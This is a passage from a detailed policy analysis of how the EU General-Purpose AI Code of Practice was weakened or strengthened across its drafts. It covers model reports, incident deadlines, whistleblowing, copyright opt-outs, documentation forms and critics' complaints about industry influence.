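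The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues omits it. Companies must still assess their Frameworks, but Measure 1.4 requires them to give the AI Office only the Framework and its updates. Officials would have good reason to want the assessment, because it has to cover any instances in which the company broke its own Framework. A little of the forward-looking material moved to the Model Report, which must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ.

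The final text still normally requires a company to submit its Model Report by the time it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. But the report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results and the description of the safeguards can come later, so for up to three weeks officials may have the company's conclusions without most of the evidence for them.

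### Whether the AI Office reads what the company read

The first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same report it used internally for its decision. The aim was presumably to stop companies from giving the regulator a more reassuring report than the one their executives read.

The chairs dropped this rule in December after some respondents advised against it. One objection was that the rule was onerous. Another was that it would make internal decisions worse. For example, the chairs said, legal departments might "require strict approval before staff research systemic risks".

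The first objection is weak, because sending an existing document usually takes less work than writing a second one. The second is more serious, because a lawyer who knows that a regulator will read the internal report has a reason to keep awkward findings out of it, or to discourage anyone from looking for them. But the same draft still required companies to report their risk assessment results from the model's whole lifecycle, so lawyers would have had much the same reason to interfere. The chairs also said only that such interference could happen, and did not cite a case.

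A narrower rule might have met the objection by letting companies write two versions, as long as they told the AI Office about any important finding that appeared only in the internal one. Instead, the chairs asked for the reasoning and information a company used to justify its release decision. In March, after feedback that many factors can go into such a decision, they limited this to why the risks were acceptable. That limit is reasonable, since the AI Office has little need to know about commercial factors such as sales forecasts.

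The final text has a partial substitute for the identity rule. For every relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and must supply more if the AI Office asks. Suppose a company reports that its model refused nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack. If three of the five samples show the model giving half the answer before it refuses, an official can see that the summary is too generous. But samples can't reveal that the company's own experts argued against the release, which an identical copy of the internal report might have revealed.

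### What goes into the report

Under the first draft, companies would report their results before and after adding safeguards, how well the safeguards worked, and enough scientific detail for someone else to judge the methods. The second draft added "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the claim that the model was safe, and the conditions under which the company's conclusions would stop being true. Both additions are in the final text in some form. They are useful because officials can check them later. If a company writes that its model is safe as long as nobody can retrain it, and then publishes the weights, officials can see from its own report that the argument has failed.

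The March draft had the longest list, with 14 items on risk assessment and mitigation alone, five of which applied only to larger companies. One of the five would have required a company to explain why each of its evaluations was state of the art. In the final text, companies keep such justifications on file and provide them if the AI Office asks, so an official has to suspect that a test is outdated before asking why the company chose it.

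Two other changes after March tightened the requirements for the report. The third draft already required companies to describe how they intended the model to behave, but it listed the details only as examples. The final text requires companies to state at least the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

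The final text also restored regular report updates for some models. The first draft would have required companies to update each report at least every six months, and some respondents read the December draft as requiring this too. In March the chairs asked for updates only after material changes. The final Measure 7.6 again requires updates at least every six months, based on a new full risk assessment, but only for companies' most capable models on the market.

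This six-month cycle has three exceptions. A company doesn't need to update the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an approved reference model. The first exception could cover a lot of models, including some that outsiders have learned to get more dangerous work out of. A separate rule may apply to those, because companies must update the report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a much better testing method, has materially undermined their case for the model's safety.

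If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment and report, it must finish both before it makes the change available. Otherwise, a company could release a weak version with a thorough report and upgrade the model a week later.

### What the public gets

Under the first draft, companies would publish their Frameworks and their reports on each model. They could remove information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The chairs asked readers how burdensome this would be, given that companies often published model cards or system cards (shorter documents describing a model, its tests and its limitations).

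Providers replied that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs' real concession came in December, when they accepted "similar documents", such as model or system cards, in place of the reports. They wrote that they had also eased the requirements by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal, but the November draft already allowed this in almost the same words.

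The second draft also suggested deadlines in three of its KPIs:

- KPI 21.1 gave companies 15 working days to publish a new or updated Framework after sending it to the AI Office.
- KPI 21.2 gave them five days from a model's release to publish the Model Report.
- KPI 21.3 gave them five days from release to publish a summary of the report, such as a model card.

KPIs 21.2 and 21.3 were poorly matched, since a company that published only a model card would have fulfilled the Commitment and KPI 21.3 but missed KPI 21.2. Publication within five days would still have let journalists and researchers read about a model's risks while its release was news. The chairs could have kept KPI 21.3 and dropped KPI 21.2, which would have meant almost no extra work for companies that already published cards at launch, but they deleted both along with all the other KPIs.

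The larger change came in March. Until then, companies were to publish by default, with redactions as the exception. Under the third draft's Commitment on public transparency, they would publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risk only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of those risks, so someone first had to find that publication was necessary. The chairs may still have expected many companies to publish their reports, because a Measure on security covers what "any publicly available copy" should reveal.

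The final Measure 10.2 still requires companies to publish only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and then only a summarised version of the Framework and the Model Reports. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure sets no deadline for publication. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the benefit to society, which all the earlier wording on redactions required them to do.

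A company does not have to publish a report for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. If all its models meet that standard, it does not have to publish a Framework either.

The final text doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary. In practice the company will decide first, and the AI Office could disagree. Outsiders will find it hard to object, because they would have to explain why they need a document they haven't seen. A company that publishes nothing can now argue that it has kept its promise, which would have been very difficult under the first draft. A decent counterargument is that some publication is nearly always necessary, since independent researchers often find flaws that companies miss, and a recital calls for interpreting the code with a focus on assessing and mitigating risk.

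The duty to publish risk assessments is among the clearest cases of dilution in the code. It is weaker, narrower and harder to enforce than it was in the November draft. It still doesn't fall below the Act, because Article 55 doesn't require companies to publish these assessments. The providers were therefore right that the early drafts went further than the law.

### Serious incidents and near misses

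Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they sign the code. The code is meant to explain what counts as an incident, what to report and how fast.

The first draft left most of the rules on incident reporting open, and the chairs asked readers how to define a serious incident. In December they adopted the Act's definition, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. They also listed eight things for companies to report, including the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. But under that draft, companies would focus on finding the types of incident that were easier to identify, and these did not include breaches of fundamental rights.

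The second draft had no fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. What counted as undue delay depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was ongoing and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond. The final text sets a deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
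| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company has five times as long to report a death as a power cut. The likely reason, judging by the December criteria, is that officials can do more about a failing power grid or a stolen model than about a death that has already happened. The deadlines apply even when a company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a late report.

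The second deadline also explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't list separately. The first report can leave out the root cause, which often takes longer to establish. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years, compared with 12 months in the second draft. These rules are much stricter and easier to check than those in the first two drafts.

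The provision on near misses, by contrast, became weaker. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't, such as when a model gives someone working instructions for disabling a water plant but the plant's staff notice the attack in time. In the first draft, a Sub-Measure had companies report near misses as well as incidents to the AI Office, but the Measure above it mentioned only incidents. The chairs resolved this inconsistency in December by encouraging companies to report near misses. They described this as an addition, although it replaced a requirement with a suggestion.

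In the final text, a near miss can oblige a company to review its Framework or update its Model Report, and a report on a serious incident must include any connected pattern of near misses. But a company doesn't have to report a near miss separately when it happens. The AI Office will often hear about it only after a real incident, or in an updated report if the near miss was bad enough to undermine the company's safety case. That is a significant loss, because near misses are a chance to learn without anyone getting hurt. One practical argument for the change is that near misses are hard to distinguish from ordinary misuse attempts, so a company with millions of users might report thousands of trivial cases. A duty to report only the most serious near misses would have avoided most of this problem.

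Two other duties about acting early disappeared. Under the first draft, companies would notify the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. The second draft still mentioned such notices in the Commitment, "where appropriate", but had no Measure for them, and the chairs did not explain why. The first two drafts also had companies decide in advance what they might do after a serious incident. The chairs removed this in March because of feedback about the complexity of real incidents. A company can still decide beforehand who has the authority to switch off access to a model, even though real incidents are hard to predict.

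### Whistleblowing

An employee may know about a danger that isn't in any of these reports. The first draft had a separate Measure under which companies would set up channels for whistleblowers, protect those whistleblowers, and tell staff about any AI Office mailbox for complaints.

Much of this is already law. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. In the second draft, the chairs listed the directive's main requirements because many stakeholders had asked them to:

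- Companies need secure and confidential channels for written and spoken reports.
- An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
- Companies must keep proper records and explain how to report a problem inside and outside the company.
- They must protect whistleblowers from retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or harassment.

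The December Commitment mostly repeated these duties for companies with more than 50 employees and encouraged smaller companies to adopt some of them. Repeating a law in a voluntary code adds little legal protection, although it may help employees learn about their rights.

The March Commitment was shorter but in one way more ambitious. Companies would promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers about the mailbox every year. This went beyond Article 87, which covers reports of infringements. For example, a researcher might think her company's tests for bioweapons are far too easy, even though the company has followed its Framework exactly. She may not know whether that breaks the law, but the March wording would still cover her because her information concerns a systemic risk.

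The final text covers whistleblower protection only under Measure 8.3, which requires companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. The last two are telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks. Another is staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

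The example on retaliation is better written than the March Commitment. It protects any person who obtained the information through work for the company, which could include a contractor, and requires only that the person have reasonable grounds to believe the information. Its list of forbidden reprisals includes legal action and negative evaluations. But because it is only an example and not a promise, a company could point to its surveys and internal channels as evidence of a healthy culture. The AI Office would then have to argue that retaliating against one researcher outweighed them, which the March text would not have required. It would probably win that argument in a blatant case.

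This reduces protection for some employees more than others. A recital confirms that the Measure doesn't affect the directive, so someone who reports a breach of the Act has the same legal rights as before. Because Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, many serious warnings will also be reports of a possible breach. The employees who lose most are those whose concerns don't amount to a possible breach, and perhaps those outside the EU. One of the December KPIs would have had companies explain the "jurisdictional affordances and limitations" of their whistleblower policies, which suggests that the chairs knew protection might vary from country to country.

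### A model released on 1 March

Suppose a company notifies the authorities on 1 October 2026 that a new model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, then releases it on Monday 1 March 2027. The table treats each text as if it were in force, counts the KPIs in the second draft as deadlines and ignores public holidays.

| Text | AI Office, before the release | AI Office, report on the model | Public |
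|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | latest Framework | before 1 March, identical to the internal version | redacted Framework and report, no date |
| Second draft | Framework, and an assessment of it by 5 November | by 1 March, ideally by 15 February | redacted report or model card by 6 March; Framework within 15 working days of the AI Office receiving it |
| Third draft | assessment of the Framework for this model by 29 October | no date in the Commitment on reports | relevant information, where necessary |
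| Final text | Framework by 5 November | by 1 March, or an interim report first and the full one by 22 March | summaries, if necessary, no date |

If the company published the model's weights on 1 March and used the full delay, people could have spent three weeks downloading and modifying the model before any official saw the detailed test results. Under the first draft, officials would have had those results before the first download, though possibly only an hour before.

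The final text is stronger on what happens after the release. If the company decided in June to give the model new tools that materially changed what it could do, it would have to finish a new assessment and an updated report before customers got the tools. If it learned on 10 May that someone had stolen the weights of an unreleased version, it would normally have to send the AI Office a first report by 15 May. The first two drafts would only have required it to report without undue delay.

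## The copyright and transparency chapters

The code's copyright and transparency chapters cover all general-purpose models, although the transparency chapter exempts many open-source ones. The March draft weakened several copyright duties, and the final text restored some of them but deleted another. Companies got a simpler transparency form with fewer questions.

### The right to opt out of training

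In the EU, copying a work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. A 2019 directive made an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and the code is written on the assumption that AI companies will rely on this exception when they collect training data. The exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out by expressly reserving the right to mine it. For online content, rightsholders can opt out with a machine-readable signal. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy, which must cover how they identify and respect these opt-outs. Under Recital 106, this requirement applies wherever in the world the provider trained the model.

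A publisher can still sue a company that has kept every promise in the code's copyright chapter. Under the European Commission's final version of the chapter, adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights". Weakening the chapter therefore doesn't make infringement legal, but it can reduce what companies promise to do in advance and what rightsholders can find out.

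### How 12 Sub-Measures became five Measures

The European Commission's first draft has three copyright Measures, with 12 Sub-Measures. The second draft has 11 Measures and 16 KPIs, the third has six Measures, and the final text has five. Slaughter and May described the cut from 11 to six as streamlining, and most of it was. For example, the chairs merged separate Measures on robots.txt, on other opt-outs and on publishing information about them. The cut from six to five, however, removed a whole subject. Copyright accounts for five of the 40 measures that the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts in the complete final code.

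None of the 16 copyright KPIs had a numerical target. Most called for some kind of record, and seven exempted small and medium-sized enterprises. In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs of the copyright section gave three examples of features they had kept: a single document describing the policy, easily accessible information about a contact point, and the possibility of lodging complaints. They did not keep the KPIs that called for a list of the pirate sites a company excluded from its crawling, or a list of the opt-out methods it respected and when it began respecting each. The second list could have helped settle whether a company was respecting the opt-out tag in a photographer's image files when it copied them.

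The table shows the operative words for the four main duties, two of which have separate parts.

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check datasets from third parties | "will undertake" due diligence | "commit to undertaking" due diligence | "will make reasonable efforts" to get information | none |
| Obey robots.txt | "will only employ" crawlers that do | "commit" to employing them | "will" employ them | "commit" to employ them |
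| Obey other opt-outs | "will make best efforts" | "commit to making best efforts" | "make best efforts" | "commit" to "identify and comply with" them |
| Prevent infringing outputs | "will implement" reasonable measures | "commit to making best efforts" | "make reasonable efforts" | "commit" to "implement" safeguards |
| Publish a summary of the copyright policy | none | "commit to making publicly available" | "are encouraged to make publicly available" | "are encouraged to make publicly available" |
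| Publish how they handle opt-outs | "will make public" | "commit to making public" | "will take reasonable measures to enable" access | "commit to take appropriate measures", including publication |

As elsewhere in the code, the choice between "will" and "commits to" matters little compared with the words that follow. For example, a company that promises its best efforts to respect opt-outs can overlook one and still keep its promise.

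### Datasets from third parties

Companies often train on data that someone else collected. If the collector ignored opt-outs, the company ends up with works whose owners had refused permission.

The December draft was the most demanding about datasets obtained from others. Companies would ask a dataset's seller for assurances about the copyright status of its contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the limits of copyright exceptions, and would check whether those assurances were plausible. If they couldn't get sufficient assurances, as with many public datasets, they would analyse random samples, without having to check every work.

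By March, the draft only required a company to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the data had followed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the collector's website. The company didn't have to act on what it found, so it could have trained on the data without breaking this Measure even if it learned that the crawler had ignored every opt-out.

The final text has no such duty. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, reports in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the chair said at the last plenary meeting that they were thinking of dropping the duty because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. Some may have complained that it was too weak, since rightsholders had good reason to think that of the March version. The chairs could have met that complaint by returning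 to the December version.

The clearest dilution in the copyright chapter concerns existing datasets. A company that crawls the web, or has someone crawl it on its behalf, must respect opt-outs, but one that downloads an existing collection of scraped articles makes no equivalent promise. This gives companies a reason to prefer data of uncertain origin. In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA had already objected that the opt-out rules covered only crawling and asked the chairs to extend them.

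Some protection remains, because the final chapter confirms that copyright law still applies to content that third parties scraped. Companies also use the documentation form to state how they obtained the rights to third-party data, unless they have already published this in their summary of training content. But only regulators can see this information, and only on request, and many open-source providers don't have to complete the documentation.

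### Robots.txt and other opt-outs

Robots.txt is a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. All four texts require companies to use crawlers that follow it, and the dispute was about whether this was enough.

Rightsholders and civil society groups thought robots.txt was not an adequate way to opt out of AI training. COMMUNIA set out the problems in *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). A website can use robots.txt to block particular crawlers, but not to forbid AI training by all of them. Only the website's operator can edit the file, so a songwriter can't use it to protect a song on someone else's platform. It is also of little use for music and films, which people mostly get outside the open web.

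The first three drafts required only best efforts for opt-outs other than robots.txt, such as a tag inside an image file. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted this difference in the March draft. The chairs argued that they could make only robots.txt compulsory because it was the only international standard available. COMMUNIA replied that neither the directive nor the AI Act requires an international standard, since the directive only calls for opt-outs to be machine-readable.

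COMMUNIA had the better legal argument, but the chairs had a practical one, since no company can program its crawlers to recognise every tag that anyone might invent. The final text is a reasonable compromise. Companies must fully comply, rather than just make "best efforts" to comply, with other opt-out protocols that an international or European standards organisation has adopted. They must also comply with state-of-the-art protocols that rightsholders widely use, once an inclusive process at EU level has produced general agreement on them. COMMUNIA welcomed this as the change it had asked for.

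The final wording improves on the March draft, which set very similar conditions but required only best efforts. Whether it improves on the first draft, from November, is less clear. That draft called for best efforts on any "appropriate machine-readable means", in line with widely used industry standards. Suppose most photo agencies adopt a new tag next year, but talks at EU level drag on. AI companies would have had to try to respect the tag straight away under the November wording, but the final wording lets them wait until the talks finish or a standards organisation adopts the tag. Ignoring it in the meantime may still infringe copyright.

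The final July text is also slightly looser on future versions of robots.txt. The March draft covered all of them automatically, but the final text covers a new version only if the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, shows that AI companies and publishers can feasibly implement it.

Two duties became weaker in December and stayed that way. The first draft required companies with a search engine to "take appropriate measures" to ensure that blocking a crawler doesn't make a site harder to find. The later texts only encourage this. A newspaper that depends on search traffic may be afraid to opt out if it thinks doing so will lower its search ranking. The first draft also required all but smaller companies to join talks on new opt-out standards if the Commission invited them, and this too became voluntary.

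### Paywalls and pirate sites

The rules on access became narrower but easier to check. In the first draft, companies committed to "ensure that they have lawful access" to protected works. In the second, they committed to making reasonable and proportionate efforts to do so. Since the March draft, they have only had to avoid bypassing technical barriers such as paywalls. COMMUNIA supported the change because the earlier wording risked creating a conflicting interpretation of "lawful access" in EU law. It is easier for an official to establish whether a crawler got around a paywall than whether a company made proportionate efforts.

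But pirate sites often have no paywall, so the code needs a separate rule for them. Under the first draft, companies would take reasonable measures to exclude "pirated sources", for instance by using the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA objected that the list records stakeholders' allegations, which the Commission hasn't endorsed. In December the chairs replaced the list with a reference to "widely known" pirate sites. In March they limited the duty to sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as pirate sites.

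The Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen criticised this limit in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, arguing that AI companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had recognised, and that court cases take a long time. The objection is fair, since a pirate can move to a new address much faster than a court can rule. The final text keeps the limit but is stricter about recognised sites. Companies must exclude them, whereas the March draft required only "reasonable efforts", and having substantial legitimate uses no longer exempts a site.

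### Outputs that reproduce protected works

Rightsholders have an interest in stopping models from reproducing their work in outputs, but COMMUNIA worried that the safeguards against this would also block legitimate uses.

The first draft encouraged companies to let others build on their models only if those customers promised to prevent repeated outputs "identical or recognisably similar to protected works". Several providers and civil society groups objected that the AI Act's copyright duty applies to companies that make models, not to the systems that others build with them. COMMUNIA added that a similar output doesn't necessarily infringe copyright. It might be a parody, a quotation or a copy for private use, and a filter that removes everything similar would block these too.

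In December the chairs removed the provision on customers' promises and made companies responsible for preventing "overfitting", which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it can repeat them. Large providers objected that the term was too vague and that models need some overfitting to perform well, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The March draft referred instead to a model memorising works to the extent that it "repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". COMMUNIA welcomed this, but the chairs later reconsidered it because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition.

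The final text avoids both terms. Companies commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". This is stricter than the March draft because it drops the word "repeatedly" and requires companies to put safeguards in place, not just make reasonable efforts. The new wording also partly meets COMMUNIA's concern. For example, the code calls for a safeguard against a request for the full text of a recent novel, but not against a request for a parody of its first page. Software may struggle to tell the two kinds of request apart in harder cases, so some companies will probably block too much.

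From the second draft on, companies also had to ban copyright-infringing uses in their terms and conditions. The March draft exempted open-source models, whose licences would no longer count as open source if they included such a ban. The final text instead requires providers of these models to warn users in the documentation. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* lists this as a new obligation.

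### What rightsholders can find out

An opt-out is hard to enforce if nobody knows which crawlers a company uses. To block a particular crawler through robots.txt, a website owner needs to know the crawler's name. A rightsholder who suspects a violation also needs to know what the company was supposed to do.

The first two drafts would have given rightsholders this information by requiring companies to publish the names of their crawlers and explain how they handled opt-outs. The second also required a public summary of the copyright policy. The March draft made the summary optional. On opt-outs, it instead required companies to take "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain the information, and mentioned publication only as an example. The European Commission said the copyright section kept the core measures in "a simplified and clearer form", but that describes this change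 poorly.

A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders wrote in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act’s GPAI* that the draft went against the aims of the AI Act, and added, "we cannot support it". Fortune (2025) reported that one of their complaints was that the draft no longer required companies to be open about how they respected opt-outs. The Commission replied that the code was a compromise and that it would look at the final version before deciding whether to approve it, but didn't address the complaint about openness.

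The chairs restored part of the duty in July. Companies must now inform rightsholders about their crawlers and opt-out measures "by making public such information", and must let them receive automatic notice of updates. COMMUNIA wrote that the final text had dropped all commitments to public disclosure. That is true of the policy summary, which is still optional, but it seems too harsh on the information about crawlers. The requirement for automatic notices goes slightly further than the December draft, which mentioned a web feed only as an example.

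The drafts strengthened the right to complain in some ways and weakened it in others. The first draft only encouraged companies to accept complaints. The second required all but smaller companies to accept them from rightsholders who believed that a company had trained on their work without permission. Since March, the text has required every signatory to accept complaints, but only about breaches of the code. The final text contains no duty to check third-party datasets, so an illustrator who finds her drawings in one may have no grounds for complaint under the code. The July text added that companies must act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

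Rightsholders were still unhappy. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published on 30 July, they wrote that the results failed to address their core concerns. The same statement, also published by European Visual Artists (2025), called the outcome "not a balanced compromise". It covered the Commission's guidelines and its template for summarising training content as well as the code. The music publishers' group IMPF (2025) accused the Commission of "betraying European culture". The criticism is justified for third-party datasets and the policy summary, but less convincing for opt-outs and outputs, where the final text is stricter than the March draft.

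### One form for the documentation

The transparency chapter covers the technical information that a company keeps about its model. The first draft had separate Measures on documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but both referred to the same table. The second draft had a single Measure and a more detailed table. In March, the chairs turned the table into the Model Documentation Form, with boxes to tick and suggested lengths, such as 20 words for the model's architecture.

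Under the final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies "may choose to complete" the Form but must document at least all the information it lists. The table, based on the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, shows who gets some of the main items.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
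|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | precise number of parameters | range | range |
| Computing power for training | two significant figures | order of magnitude | no |
| Energy used for training | yes | yes | no |
| Type and source of training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Subjects, languages and regions in the data | yes | yes | no |
| How the company obtained and selected the data | yes | yes | no |
| Intended or restricted uses | yes | yes | yes |
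| Hardware and software needed to use the model | no | no | yes |

Companies building on the model receive their part of the documentation without asking. The AI Office has to request its part and state its legal basis and purpose. It can ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office.

A standard form saves companies work and lets officials find each item in the same place. An industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed the section's "stronger alignment" with the AI Act but found much of the draft too complex.

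But the chairs also removed questions. The second draft would have had companies document:

- the names of the organisations that managed the people who created or labelled training data, with the number and location of those people
- the period during which the company collected data by each method
- the share of the data that came from each source
- the location of the training hardware, its energy mix and the resulting emissions
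- all tests of the model and their results

Most of these cuts leave regulators with less information, but they don't clearly take the code below what the Act requires. For example, the Act requires companies to document energy consumption, but not emissions. The table in the second draft also called for details of each web crawler, but companies must now publish most of those details under the copyright chapter.

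The Form's omission of test results is harder to defend. Article 53 requires technical documentation to include the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", yet the final Form has no row for either. Providers of models with systemic risk must document both under the Safety and Security chapter, but a provider of a smaller model could complete the Form and still lack something the law requires. The AI Office can request additional information, so this gap may harm companies that rely on the Form more than it harms the regulator.

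The rules on acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, became much looser. The first two drafts listed ten essential elements of such a policy, including forbidden uses and the criteria for closing an account. The final Form requires only a link to the policy, a copy of it, or a note that none exists.

Companies that build on a model now automatically get fewer details about it, but they can ask for more, and the provider has a deadline to answer. The December draft would have given them a general description of the training data. Now a firm developing a medical assistant in Polish might be told only that the data included text from web crawling, along with a summary of how the provider cleaned it. The firm can ask how much Polish or medical text the data included. The provider must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the firm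 needs the information to understand the model for its product and to comply with the Act. The European Commission's third draft required only that providers act "in a timely manner".

The same draft would have had companies keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after they withdrew the model. The final text counts the ten years from the model's release. For a model released in 2026 and withdrawn in 2031, the period would end in 2036 instead of 2041.

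The public gets almost none of this information. All four texts only encourage companies to consider publishing it, so this part of the code was never strong and did not get weaker. The public's main source is the summary of training content that Article 53 requires, and the AI Office wrote the template for it separately from the code. Under an early outline of the template, companies would have listed only the top 10% of the web domains they had used. Civil society groups and rightsholders wanted complete lists, while providers opposed naming any domains, as COMMUNIA reported from a working group meeting.

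## Who called the code watered down, and how the chairs answered

Critics complained about the code in two main rounds, first about the third draft in March and April 2025 and then about the final text in July. In between, the chairs changed several of the disputed provisions, so some complaints that were fair in the spring no longer apply to the text that companies can sign.

### Complaints about the third draft

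The publishers' association STM made the most sweeping complaint, writing in *EU Code of Practice for AI companies released as a watered-down draft* that the chairs had weakened every provision and that there were "no new gains". This is too strong even for the copyright section, because the March draft extended to smaller companies the duty to accept complaints.

The complaint with the most political weight came from people who had negotiated the Act. On 25 March, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They asked her to reject the code if it did not cover these risks. Seven of the eight signatories were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political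 groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's Council presidency.

They were right about the direction of change. Both earlier drafts had risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination on the main list, but the third moved them to a separate list "for potential consideration", as Fortune (2025) reported. "Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, though, since a company still had to assess such a risk if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

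The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused two legal questions: whether a model falls under the rules on systemic risk, which can depend on its capabilities or its reach, and which risks the provider must then assess. In the negotiators' view, once the rules apply to a model, its provider must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, regardless of how advanced the capability behind it is.

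The chairs read the Act differently. In a July statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chapter's chairs wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. Suppose a popular chatbot gives women slightly worse career advice than men, as older and weaker chatbots also did. The negotiators could call this a systemic risk because it affects millions of people, but under the chairs' reading it probably isn't one.

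The Act partly supports each side. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but it also describes the risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, a part the negotiators left out when they quoted the definition. Their memory of what they intended is useful evidence, but it can't override the wording.

Civil society groups objected to the same change. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, quotes the draft's explanation that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters also argued that developers can't know all the uses of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build on it should be responsible for human rights abuses. CDT replied that the other laws don't deal adequately with these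 risks unless the code contains specific protections.

The drafters' argument works well when a bank uses a model to reject loan applications, because the bank chose that use. It works less well when the developer trained a bias into the model, because every company that builds on the model inherits the bias and may be unable to remove it.

5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that the draft had departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which accepts that general-purpose models pose risks to fundamental rights. This was awkward for the chairs because Bengio had led the work on that report.

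*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, lists other concerns about the draft, including weaker disclosure and "a retreat from default third-party evaluation". The complaint about evaluation is reasonable if the draft is compared with the first one, but wrong if it is compared with the second, because the March text made outside assessment the default again.

On 2 April, De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that Reporters Without Borders had gone further and left the process, denouncing "the exorbitant weight of industry".

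Schaake told Fortune that the negotiators had used strong wording about the law's scope, and that the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders further". The Commission would not take a position until the final draft. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and left fairly optimistic that the chairs could still reverse the change.

### The investigation of industry access

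On 30 April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published an investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had successfully lobbied for a much weaker code.

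The main advantage was the separate workshops that model providers had with the chairs. Fifteen of the invited organisations, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. France's Mistral was among the European companies. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. According to the groups' sources, these organisations didn't receive the minutes either, although they had been told they would.

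Those organisations took part in working-group meetings and large plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told attendees there that "only minor changes" were possible.

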